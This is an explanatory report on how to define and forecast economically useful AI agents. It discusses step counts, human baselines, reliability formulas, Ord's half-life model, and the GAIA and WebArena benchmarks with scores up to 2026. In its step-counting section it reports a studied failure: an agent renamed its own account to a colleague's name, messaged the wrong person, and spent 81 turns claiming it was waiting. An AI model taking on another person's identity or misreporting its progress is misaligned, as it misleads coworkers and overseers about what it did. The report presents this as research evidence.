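# Defining and measuring economically useful AI agents: multi-step autonomy, GAIA and WebArena

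## Why forecasters need a threshold for useful AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Chatbots use the same sort of model, a large neural network that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue text sensibly. If someone asks for a kettle, a chatbot writes a paragraph about kettles, whereas an agent can open the shop's website and order one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a primer for economists, gives the example of Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and which uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, points out that agents can cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it when a person acts on what they produce.

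Forecasters want to know when agents will become economically useful, meaning roughly when it will be profitable to give them work that people do now. A small example task helps show why this is awkward to forecast.

### Buying a kettle

Suppose someone wants a 1.7-litre kettle by Friday, at the lower of the prices in two online shops. She might go about it like this:

1. Search the first shop for kettles of that size.
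2. Pick the cheapest one that will arrive by Friday.
3. Note its price, with delivery.
4. Search the second shop.
5. Pick the cheapest one there that will arrive by Friday.
6. Note that price too.
7. Compare the two and put the cheaper kettle in the cart.
8. Enter the address and choose the delivery date.
9. Pay, and check the confirmation.

Each line is one step of the task, but a step count means little without a stated unit. The same errand could be described in three steps instead of nine ("find, compare, order"), or in several dozen if each click and keystroke counted. Steps also vary between shops. Yu Su (2025) observes in *Computer Use*, an essay on agents that operate computers, that some sites take the customer through login, address, shipping and payment in that order, while others accept payment first and set up the account afterwards.

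An agent works through the errand in a loop. Software called the scaffold shows the model the instruction and the current web page, the model produces the next action, and the scaffold carries it out and shows the model the resulting page. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold cuts it off. The scaffold also supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory. (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which describes much the same cycle of planning and acting, divides this software into a "harness" and a "scaffold"; here "scaffold" covers both.) The scaffold can determine whether an agent succeeds. If it keeps no record of the price in the first shop, the model can't compare prices at step 7.

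A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. The usual result is a success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly with one attempt at each. Marking is generally all or nothing, so an agent that chooses the right kettle but sends it to the wrong address fails the task. When researchers give the same tasks to people, the people's success rate is the human baseline. It is seldom 100%, because people also make mistakes.

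### Why "economically useful" is hard to forecast

In an example with invented figures, two forecasters watch an agent order a kettle 100 times, and it succeeds 80 times. Ordering by hand takes 12 minutes. With the agent, somebody spends two minutes checking each order and then fixes the 20 failures. If each fix takes half an hour, the agent uses an average of eight minutes of human time per order, which saves four minutes. If each fix takes an hour, because the wrong kettle has arrived and has to be sent back, the average rises to 14 minutes, two more than ordering by hand.

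The forecasters can agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether the agent is economically useful. One thinks it is because mistakes do little harm on many errands, while the other thinks it plainly isn't because no shop would keep an assistant who got one order in five wrong. Neither is wrong about the facts, so another year of better data would not settle the disagreement.

*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) helps clarify what forecasters are arguing about by distinguishing technical capability, system efficiency and organisational value. Technical capability is whether the system reaches an end state that an outsider can check, and system efficiency is how much time, memory and money it takes to get there. Organisational value is what remains after an organisation has accounted for setup, supervision, correction, maintenance and the harm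 from errors. A success rate measures technical capability, but calling an agent "economically useful" is a claim about organisational value, which depends on who is using the agent and for what.

In his essay, Su estimates that many uses of an unattended agent need a success rate of about 95% or more. The required rate varies considerably between uses, however, so no single figure marks the point at which agents become useful. Su also expects much of their value to come from tasks that nobody does now because they are too tedious, such as claiming small refunds or fixing dead links on a website. An agent that claimed those refunds would create value without replacing anybody's work, so a forecaster watching for savings on wages would miss it.

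People already disagree about whether AI has met a published definition. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met that definition. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, rejected the claim and called for clearer milestones. Both sides had access to the same model and the same definition. Richard Ngo had a similar difficulty with a more modest prediction. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) he gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 neural networks would beat any human at writing down "effective multi-step real-world plans". Both "effective" and "multi-step" can be interpreted in many ways. The prediction proved controversial, and he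 had to add clarifications.

A forecast is much more useful if an outsider can determine afterwards whether it came true. Otherwise nobody can score the forecasters, and a forecaster who was wrong can always say that the predicted event happened in some other sense.

### A working threshold

One question that a stranger might be able to settle is whether an AI agent completes tasks of more than five steps, without human help, at roughly human level. This working definition of a useful agent has no official standing.

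The threshold includes task length because single actions are no longer the main difficulty for agents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with performing any one of them. Errors can also accumulate over a long task, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. In the kettle errand, an agent that misreads the delivery date at step 2 can carry out the remaining seven steps perfectly and still buy the wrong thing.

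"Without human help" means that nobody corrects the agent, gives it a hint or takes over between the instruction and the result. This is the easiest condition to check, and it excludes chatbots. But it doesn't quite describe good service. A human assistant would probably ask whether the customer minds a plastic kettle, and Su notes that people often can't state their preferences until they have seen some of the options. Shunyu Yao (2025) similarly complains in *The Second Half* that in tests generally, an agent receives the task once and is graded on the outcome, while real work involves talking to somebody throughout. An agent might therefore meet the autonomy condition and be less pleasant to work with than one that stopped to ask.

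To judge whether an agent performs at "roughly human level", forecasters must compare its success rate with a human baseline on the same tasks. A careful forecaster specifies in advance which humans to use and how close the agent must come to them. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a set of personal predictions for that year, including one that AI would match or beat "a typical ten year old" at Pokémon or another video game of about the same difficulty. The prediction allowed no special training for the game and only a generic scaffold, with no more help than an existing public attempt had used. This wording specifies the comparison group and rules out the most obvious loophole, a scaffold that does the hard part itself.

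### GAIA and WebArena

Two benchmarks come close to testing these conditions. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023) has 466 questions that are simple to understand but tedious to answer, because they require some combination of browsing, reading files and reasoning. People answered 92% of them correctly, compared with 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4 with plugins. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) has 812 tasks to complete on working imitations of several kinds of website, including a shop and a discussion forum. People completed 78.24% of the tasks, and the best agent based on GPT-4 completed 14.41%.

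Each benchmark covers part of the kettle errand. GAIA covers looking up and comparing, but it does not require an agent to book or post anything on a live website. WebArena can include the purchase, and it marks such a task by checking that an order exists. The benchmarks also count in different units. WebArena counts a click on "Add to Cart" as one action, whereas Mialon and colleagues counted the steps their own annotators took for GAIA, though they concede that a step has no single definition. By that count, GAIA's easiest questions need no more than five steps, so the working threshold begins at about the upper limit of GAIA's easiest level.

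Such benchmarks let forecasters predict a score by a set date. In March 2024, romeodean (2024), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, asked *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?* and posted a companion question, *What will be the best score on the WebArena benchmark before 2025?* Both resolved in January 2025, at 65.12 for GAIA and 57.1 for WebArena, without anyone having to decide whether agents had become useful. The scores also show how outdated the 2023 results had become.

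Even a number like that describes a particular combination of parts. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional tasks, treats performance as depending jointly on the model, the tools, the environment and the method of checking. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents through the same tests, Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% on GAIA's public questions in one scaffold, at a cost of $1,686, and 64.8% in another, at a cost of $666. The second run also had the model on a "high" setting, so the scaffold may not explain the difference. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, went from 56.4% to 64.2% with that setting in the same scaffold. A forecast about Claude Opus 4's score on GAIA would therefore need to state which scaffolds and settings count.

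### Passing a test and earning a wage

The threshold is a proxy for economic usefulness, much as employers use exam grades as a proxy for ability at work. The working threshold covers steps, help and human-level performance but not pay, so an agent could cross it without doing anything a customer would buy.

In March 2025, METR wrote that the leading models outperformed experts on most exam-style problems, but that the best agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. Agents have improved since then, but the gap between test results and practical usefulness is still a concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of test results to overstate how useful a system is in practice. *Agents' Last Exam* (June 2026) states that strong benchmark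 results have not turned into economically meaningful deployment across many professional domains.

People disagree about the cause. *Agents' Last Exam* attributes it largely to the tests, which rarely measure sustained performance on valuable work, and proposes a benchmark of more than 1,000 professional tasks developed with over 250 industry experts. On the hardest tier, the average agent fully completed fewer than 1% of the tasks. Yao sees a deeper problem in how testing works, because benchmarks treat every task as a fresh start, while a software engineer gets better at a job as she gets to know the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its own test tasks are much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, since most jobs involve other people and have no automatic marking. *READY or Not* (2026) treats deployment as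 a separate problem. Once the capability tests are over, deployers still have to work out how much human oversight an agent needs to reach a set level of reliability, and the cheapest way to provide it.

If the problem is that the tests contain the wrong tasks, better tasks should produce scores that track economic use. But if the problem is the cost of checking the work and repairing failures, an agent could do very well on realistic tasks and still not be worth employing for some of them. The kettle example is a reason to take that cost seriously, since the agent's success rate was 80% in both versions and only the cost of a failure changed.

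Several kinds of evidence help show how large the gap is. Controlled tests such as GAIA and WebArena give every agent the same tasks under known conditions. Audits check the scoring, because a benchmark can fail an agent that did the task correctly or pass one that did nothing. Reliability studies repeat a task, or change it slightly, to see whether an agent that succeeded once will succeed again, and related studies measure how long tasks can get before agents start to fail. Work-sample studies give agents tasks that people do for a living and compare the results with those people's work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* is a small, informal version of such a study, in which a member of the research group gave agents three tasks drawn mostly from his own job. Field evidence comes from firms and workers who already use agents and have to supervise them and fix their mistakes.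 Old forecasts whose dates have passed show how well people have been able to predict agents' progress.

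## Definition and theory: what "more than five steps at human level" can mean

The working threshold's conditions on length, help and human level each have several reasonable readings, and whether an agent meets the threshold can depend on which readings are used.

### What counts as a step

A customer who wants a refund for a faulty kettle would probably describe the job in four steps. An agent that works through a browser needs 20 steps for the same job, because it has to perform every click and text entry separately.

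| Stage | Browser actions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Click "Sign in"; type the email address; type the password; click "Continue" | 4 |
| Find the order | Click "My orders"; type "kettle" in the search box; click "Search"; click the order | 4 |
| Fill in the return form | Click "Return item"; open the list of reasons; choose "Faulty"; describe the fault; click "Add photo"; choose the photo; choose a refund to the card | 7 |
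| Book a collection | Click "Collect from home"; choose the date; choose the time; click "Confirm"; click "Download label" | 5 |

If the shop lets other software send it requests directly, an agent might need only three tool calls, one each to look up the order, open the return and book the courier. A person might take six minutes. The job therefore has more than five steps if each browser action or minute of work counts as a step, but not if each stage or tool call does.

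Steps are no easier to count in real runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that "No single step count defines a long task". It describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and had 98 steps if counted by agent actions, or 201 if counted by log entries. Only two of the actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

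A forecaster also has to decide whose steps to count. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. The count varies between systems too. In the collection that supplied most of their failed runs, which used questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark, the median run took about 33 steps in one multi-agent system and 10 in another. If forecasters count the agent's own actions, an inefficient agent can meet the length condition on a very simple task. Counting the steps in a person's solution, recorded before any agent tries the task, is safer. Two people may solve the task by different routes, but the agent's performance can't change the count.

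Counting minutes of human work avoids the question of where one step ends and the next begins. One weakness is that two tasks can take a person equally long but differ greatly in difficulty for a language model. A commenter on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* gave the example of summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor, which might each take a person a month. The commenter expected language models to manage the summary fairly soon but never the design.

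### "Human level" and "without help"

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo compares a system with most human experts, who get a fixed time for the task. He prefers experts because laypeople have little experience of most tasks, and he doubts that beating "most humans" at chess means much. One objection in the comments was that the time limit leaves out what the expert learned beforehand, such as the years of study a grandmaster brings to a one-second look at a chessboard.

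The people an agent should be compared with depend on the job. Ordinary shoppers are a fair standard for returning a kettle, which nearly anyone with a bank card can do, but an agent that does a company's accounts should be compared with accountants. Human baselines also differ between benchmarks, so an agent that scores 80% is slightly above the baseline on WebArena and well below it on GAIA.

A person and an agent with the same average success rate can also differ in consistency. Suppose that each completes 78 tasks out of 100. The person completes the same 78 every time, because the other 22 need knowledge that she lacks, while the agent has an independent 78% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If both go through the set three times, the person completes 78 tasks on all three occasions and the agent only about 47. An employer can learn which tasks to give the person, but can't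 predict which of the agent's attempts will fail, so somebody should check its work. A forecaster who cares about this difference has to ask for consistency across repeated runs as well as a success rate.

"Without help" is partly a matter of degree. *Long-Horizon Autonomy*, an online survey of agents that work for hours or days, lists five levels. At the lowest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the person reviews the work at milestones, and at the third, only when the agent has finished. At the two highest levels, the agent interrupts only for exceptions, or runs in the background and reports significant events. The working threshold excludes the two lowest levels. A single confirmation before payment is harder to classify. It doesn't help the agent if the customer clicks "yes" without looking, but if she notices that the kettle in the cart is plastic and sends the agent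 back, she has done part of the job.

Retries raise the same problem. An agent with a 60% chance of success has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but someone still has to pick out the attempt that worked. Automatic tests can sometimes do this for a computer program, but a person would probably have to check a kettle.

### Why small error rates matter over many steps

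Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a mistake at any step ruins the task. The chance of getting the first step right is p. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one step doesn't affect the chances at the next, the chance of getting the first two right is p × p. Continuing to the end gives

P(success) = pⁿ

If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, it completes 77% of five-step tasks, 60% of ten-step tasks, 36% of 20-step tasks and 0.6% of 100-step tasks.

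Rearranging the formula shows that an agent needs a success rate of p = S^(1/n) at each step to complete a share S of the tasks. Matching GAIA's human baseline of 92% on ten-step tasks requires a success rate of about 99.2% per step, or one mistake in every 120 steps. Matching WebArena's 78.24% on tasks of the same length requires about 97.6%, or one mistake in about 41. GAIA's baseline is 14 points higher and allows only about a third as many mistakes.

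### Do steps really fail independently?

Agents often succeed despite making mistakes. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer, and counted each turn of the agent as a step. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a lower figure for agents doing online research, with errors in 36.9% of successful runs.

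Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, instead measured how often agents succeeded after a first mistake. Across 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, they did so in only 30.5% of cases. This is compatible with the 71%, because most successful runs can contain repaired errors even when most runs with errors fail. Rahman and colleagues also used a stricter definition, counting only mistakes that led away from any path that could still solve the task.

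The effect of repairs on the formula is easy to work out. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) supposes that the agent checks each step as it goes. The check catches a real error with probability c and the agent then fixes it with probability r. It also raises a false alarm over a correct step with probability f, and the needless correction spoils the step with probability b. The reliability of a checked step is

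p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

With p = 0.95 again, c = 0.8, r = 0.75, f = 0.02 and b = 0.5, p′ is about 97%, and success rises from 60% to 74% over ten steps and from 36% to 55% over 20. But a bad checker lowers success. With c and r both at 0.5, f at 0.1 and b at 0.3, success over ten steps drops from 60% to about 51%, because the agent spoils good steps more often than it rescues bad ones.

Checks also have to come in time. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, which had a median length of 27 steps, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and agents had a median of one step left to correct it. In one run, an agent's command to move into a project's folder failed without a message at step 2, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder before an error appeared at step 23. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the decisive step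 also came early, at a median of 27% of the way through 60 coding runs. Nine of those runs were lost within the first five steps, and another nine only at the last step. Using a single p for every step ignores this variation in when runs fail.

Even if every mistake were fatal, multiplying the steps' separate success rates could give the wrong answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a coin toss. Suppose step 1 succeeds if the coin lands heads, and step 2 succeeds if the same toss lands tails. Each step succeeds 50% of the time, so multiplying gives a 25% success rate for the task, but the task never succeeds. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time.

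Agents' errors do seem to cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Estimating p as the share of all steps that are correct includes these follow-on errors, so the estimate is too low for predicting how often an agent finishes a task without a mistake.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if steps were independent, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. Correlation can't be the whole explanation, because if each step's reliability stays the same, concentrating errors in a few runs leaves more runs without errors, as in the version of the coin example where both steps need heads. For reliability to fall faster, later steps must be less reliable, either because the agent deteriorates or because longer tasks contain harder steps.

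Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. If half the tasks are easy, with 99% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 91%, the average is still 95%. But success over 20 steps is 48% instead of 36%, because the agent still completes most of the easy tasks. Over 40 steps it is 35% instead of 13%. Someone who saw only the averages might think the agent became more careful as it went along, although its error rate per step on each task never changed.

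### Ord's half-life, and the objections

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford replaced the step with the minute. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, where a minute means the amount of work a person would do in that time. The agent then has a half-life h, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

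S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the pⁿ model with very small steps, and the choice of unit no longer matters, since one 60-minute task carries the same risk of failure as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

Ord tested the idea on METR's results for 170 tasks, mostly in software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes. A 59-minute half-life predicts about 19 minutes for 80%, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. His curve fitted the results about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also implies that an agent will succeed 99% of the time only on tasks about a seventieth as long as those it completes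 half the time. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

He raised some objections himself. The people in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate allows. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the data may combine strong and weak performers, just as an average can combine easy and hard tasks. He also warned that the pattern might not hold outside METR's tasks. A half-life also predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50%, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts it at between a quarter and a sixth.

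In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve in which the failure rate could rise or fall during a task, and for every model it appeared to fall. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this as probably right. The curve is S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. At k = 1 it is the half-life again, and below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Agents came out at about 0.6 and people at about 0.37. Here is what the two curves imply for an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks:

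| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a two-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% |

The falling rate is better news for long tasks and worse news for short ones, since more of the failures come early.

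Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that METR's curve cannot show whether the failure rate falls at all. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, and so can tasks on which the failure rate rises. Running the same task repeatedly provides some of the missing information. If the risk per minute is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at both of two runs of a one-hour task as at one run of a two-hour task. If the risk rises during a task, the agent is less likely to succeed at the single long run. Zhao found signs of a rising risk for the five leading models in METR's older data set, but in the newer set the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings rest on assumptions that the data can't verify, and they might only mean that the tasks get harder for agents faster than they get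 longer for people.

So Ord's first argument is still a rough guide for tasks near the length an agent completes half the time. It is much less reliable for estimating the length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time. Ord now calls that length deeply uncertain, and for much useful work it matters more than the 50% length.

### Why five, and what the number misses now

Five steps was close to the limit of what agents could do in 2023 and 2024. If a typical WebArena task took ten actions, the best GPT-4 agent's success rate of 14.41% would correspond to about 82% reliability per action, which gives 38% over five steps and 2% over 20. This crude calculation suggests that a threshold of about five steps, the upper limit of GAIA's easiest level, was informative because agents would have completed most tasks of one or two steps and failed nearly all tasks of 20.

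Agents have since moved well beyond that point. According to *Long-Horizon Autonomy*, leading models succeeded half the time on tasks about four minutes long in early 2023 and about five hours long in late 2025. At high reliability, five-step tests barely separate agents. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 95% of five-step tasks, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes 99.5%, a gap that a few badly marked tasks could hide. On 500-step tasks, the same agents complete 0.7% and 61%.

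"More than five" also has no upper limit, so it covers both the kettle return, counted in clicks, and a week of programming. In longer work, files and prices change while the agent is working, and it has to keep track of decisions it made hours earlier. A step count doesn't capture these difficulties. Wang and colleagues therefore call a task long when its outcome depends on keeping information, handling dependencies or recovering over repeated interactions. This probably describes long work better, but people could easily disagree about whether a particular task qualifies. A step count taken from a human solution is cruder but easier to check.

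### A question that a stranger could resolve

The model question for the table below is "Will an independent test published by 31 December 2027 show an AI agent answering at least 87% of the listed GAIA questions correctly?" Suppose that in November 2027 a university group tests a company's agent, which answers 88% of the listed questions correctly, with one attempt at each, at an average cost of $3.80. The question resolves Yes under the wording in the middle column, but any one of the changes in the right column would make it resolve No. All the results are invented.

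| Clause | Wording | Change that gives No |
|---|---|---|
| Task set and unit of steps | GAIA's public questions for which a human solution has more than five steps, in a list attached when the forecast opens | Use the questions on which the agent made more than five tool calls. It made most calls where it was struggling, and answered only 74% of those correctly |
| Success rate | At least 87% | At least 90% |
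| Human comparison | Five points below the 92% that people scored on GAIA as a whole | Five points below specialists, who scored 96% on the listed questions |
| Attempts | One submitted answer per question | Three answers per question, all correct. The agent managed this on 79% |
| Help | Nobody sends the agent a message, approves an action or corrects it | Passing a website's "are you human?" test for the agent also counts as help. The group did this twice |
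| Cost cap | An average of $5 per question at list prices, including discarded runs | An average of $2 |
| Source | A public report, with a result for every question, from a group that did not build the agent | GAIA's own leaderboard only. The company never submitted the agent |
| Date | Published by 31 December 2027 | Published by 31 October 2027 |

The 92% human score covers all of GAIA, including its easiest tasks, so people would probably score somewhat lower on the listed tasks. The question still fixes the number at 87% in advance, because a slightly unfair number causes less trouble than arguing about the right one after the results are in.

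Careless wording about attempts can also change the answer from No to Yes. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to judge several runs by an agent and select the best. On Terminal-Bench this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, enough to cross an 87% bar without any change to the agent. On SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, the gain was much smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. The model question allows this selection because the agent still submits only one answer, but the discarded runs count towards the cost.

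Under this wording, the question resolves No if nobody runs the test, regardless of what agents can do by then. The author could instead cancel the question in that case, and a forecaster who expects few independent tests should then give Yes a higher probability than under the current wording.

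## Controlled tests: GAIA's questions for general assistants

GAIA dates from November 2023, when language models could plausibly pass the American bar exam but were poor at looking things up. Mialon and colleagues wanted questions that were easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. One question includes a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. Most people could find the answer, +4.6, with a search engine and a calculator.

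### Writing and marking the questions

The researchers wrote the first questions themselves, then paid annotators from the data company Surge AI to write more in the same style. Each question had to rely on a stable source, such as a Wikipedia page or an attached file. Its answer had to be a number or a few words, stay the same over time, and appear nowhere on the internet in plain text, so that a model could not recite it. These rules make many questions sound unnatural. A real customer probably wouldn't specify Wikipedia's 2020 figures, but without the date the answer might change whenever somebody edited the page.

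Two more annotators then answered each new question independently. A question passed if both agreed with its writer, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. Mialon and colleagues fixed or dropped the rest. Of 623 new questions, 68% passed as first written, but at the hardest level only 47% did, probably because a long chain of lookups leaves more room for ambiguity. Writing and checking each question took about two hours of annotator time.

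The agent must end with a "final answer" in a prescribed format, which a program compares with the one correct answer, ignoring small differences. In one example, GPT-4 added up a fast-food chain's sales from a spreadsheet and answered "$89706.00", which the program accepted as equal to 89706.00. The program doesn't check how the agent reached its answer, so an answer that is correct only because two errors cancelled out still earns full marks.

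The answers to 165 of the 466 questions, called the validation set, are public (the paper gives 166, but later users count 165). The remaining questions form the test set, and their answers are secret. To get a test score, developers run their agent and send its answers to Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, which marks them. A high score on the validation set is less impressive because developers can check every answer while they adjust the agent. Leaked answers are also a concern.

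### A Level 3 question, step by step

GAIA has three levels of difficulty, and the paper's sample question from the hardest, Level 3, begins with a photograph. Two astronauts appear in NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, one of them much smaller than the other. The agent has to identify the smaller astronaut's NASA intake group and say which member of it had spent the least time in space by August 2023, and how many minutes that was. Members who never flew don't count. A person might proceed like this:

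1. Find the picture for that date.
2. Work out who is in it. Alan Bean is standing on the Moon, and Pete Conrad, who took the photograph, appears as a small reflection in Bean's visor.
3. Find Conrad's intake group, which is NASA's second, from 1962.
4. List its nine members.
5. Look up how long each of them spent in space.
6. Remove Elliot See, who died before he could fly.
7. Pick the shortest total, which belongs to Ed White, who flew once, on Gemini 4.
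8. Convert his 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes into 5,876 minutes.
9. Write the surname and the number in the required format.

The steps are fairly simple, but a mistake at step 2 makes the final answer wrong and is easy to miss. Bean joined NASA in a different group, so an agent that picks him can carry out every later step correctly and still report the wrong astronaut. An agent that skips step 6 will probably answer "See; 0". The question requires a comma in numbers above a thousand, but the published answer is "White; 5876", so a fair marking program would have to accept the number with or without the comma.

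### Which questions take more than five steps

Mialon and colleagues set the levels by how many steps and tools the annotators used. The table gives their definitions and results. The number of public questions at each level comes from *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a later study that used the whole validation set.

| Level | Steps and tools | Questions (public) | People's score | People's average time | GPT-4 with plugins |
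|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tools, or one tool and at most 5 steps | 146 (53) | 93.9% | 6.8 minutes | 30.3% |
| 2 | Roughly 5 to 10 steps, with different tools | 245 (86) | 91.8% | 10.5 minutes | 9.7% |
| 3 | Any number of steps and tools | 75 (26) | 87.3% | 17.7 minutes | 0% |

The 320 questions at Levels 2 and 3, 69% of the total, generally take more than five steps, but the level definitions are loose. The paper's sample Level 1 question, about how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne, took its writer eight steps and eight minutes to answer. Clicking the top search result and scrolling down to the number each counted as a step. The annotator's recorded step count is therefore a better guide than the level.

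Later papers sometimes define GAIA's difficulty levels differently. *ReThinker* (2026) defines Level 1 questions as those needing fewer than five steps and Level 3 questions as those needing more than ten. The original definitions allow five steps at Level 1 and set no minimum at Level 3, so a question with fewer steps can be Level 3 if it involves difficult web navigation. *ReThinker* also used only the 103 validation questions that need no images or other files, so its scores aren't comparable with scores on all 165.

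### The human baseline and the claim about general intelligence

The human score of 92% is the share of correct answers that the two additional annotators gave, during the checking stage, to questions that passed. This slightly overstates human performance, because a question that both checkers got wrong could not pass as written, even if it was fair. The method could therefore never have produced a score below 50%. Since at most one checker could be wrong on any question that passed, an 8% error rate means that one of them was wrong on about 16% of those questions.

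GAIA's annotators checked the questions by answering them as non-specialists, but they weren't quite average people. All lived in the United States, most had at least a bachelor's degree, and about one in six had a PhD. They scored about 91% on Levels 2 and 3 combined, which is the fairer human baseline for a threshold of more than five steps.

GPT-4 also had human help in scoring 15%, because a person chose its plugins for each question. AutoGPT, a scaffold that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, scored 14.4% at Level 1, 0.4% at Level 2 and 0% at Level 3, or about 5% overall. That 5% is the better starting point for a threshold that forbids human help.

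Based on the gap between people and machines, Mialon and colleagues proposed that artificial general intelligence depends on a system being as robust as the average person on questions like GAIA's. They added that a system able to solve GAIA would arguably be a "competent" general AI, a level in an existing ranking of AI systems. They thought harder exams seemed to be the wrong test, partly because models had overtaken people on exams in subjects such as law while failing at tasks that nearly anybody can do. They also argued that a long chain of steps with a single checkable answer is difficult to fake. They cited Ngo's timed comparisons and noted that people needed about 6 to 17 minutes for GAIA's questions.

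A system that fails GAIA's questions plausibly isn't general yet, but it is much less plausible that every system which passes is general. Ngo's comparison is with experts across most tasks, whereas GAIA covers one kind of task and used non-specialists. Developers can also build an agent specifically to answer such questions. Mialon and colleagues call GAIA a first step and warn against treating it as general proof that an assistant works.

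### Scores since 2023

Scores on GAIA rose quickly. Trase, a company that builds agents, topped the leaderboard in September 2024 with 35.55% and later reached 66.78% on the test set. In February 2025 OpenAI announced a score on the validation set for Deep Research, its agent for online research. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Deep Research at 67.36% with one attempt per question and 72.57% when OpenAI combined 64 attempts by looking for agreement among them.

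The highest scores since then have come from ensembles, which are agents that combine several models. Steel.dev's April 2026 list has two ensembles tied at 92.36%, one from Alibaba Cloud and one called openJiuwen-deepagent. In June, CustomGPT.ai Research Lab v22, which combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, reached 93.36%. Agents that use a single model have scored lower. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (August 2026) reports that its scaffold, NIS-Agent, scored 81.21% on the validation set with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

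| Date | System | Models | Questions | Who ran it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | One | All 466 | GAIA's creators | 15% |
| February 2025 | Deep Research | One | Validation | Its developer | 67.36% |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4, high setting | One | Validation | Holistic Agent Leaderboard, independently | 64.85% |
| By April 2026 | OPS-Agentic-Search (Alibaba Cloud) | Several | Test | Its developer; Hugging Face marked the answers | 92.36% |
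| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai Research Lab v22 | Several | Test | Its developer; Hugging Face marked the answers | 93.36% |
| August 2026 | NIS-Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One | Validation | Its developers | 81.21% |

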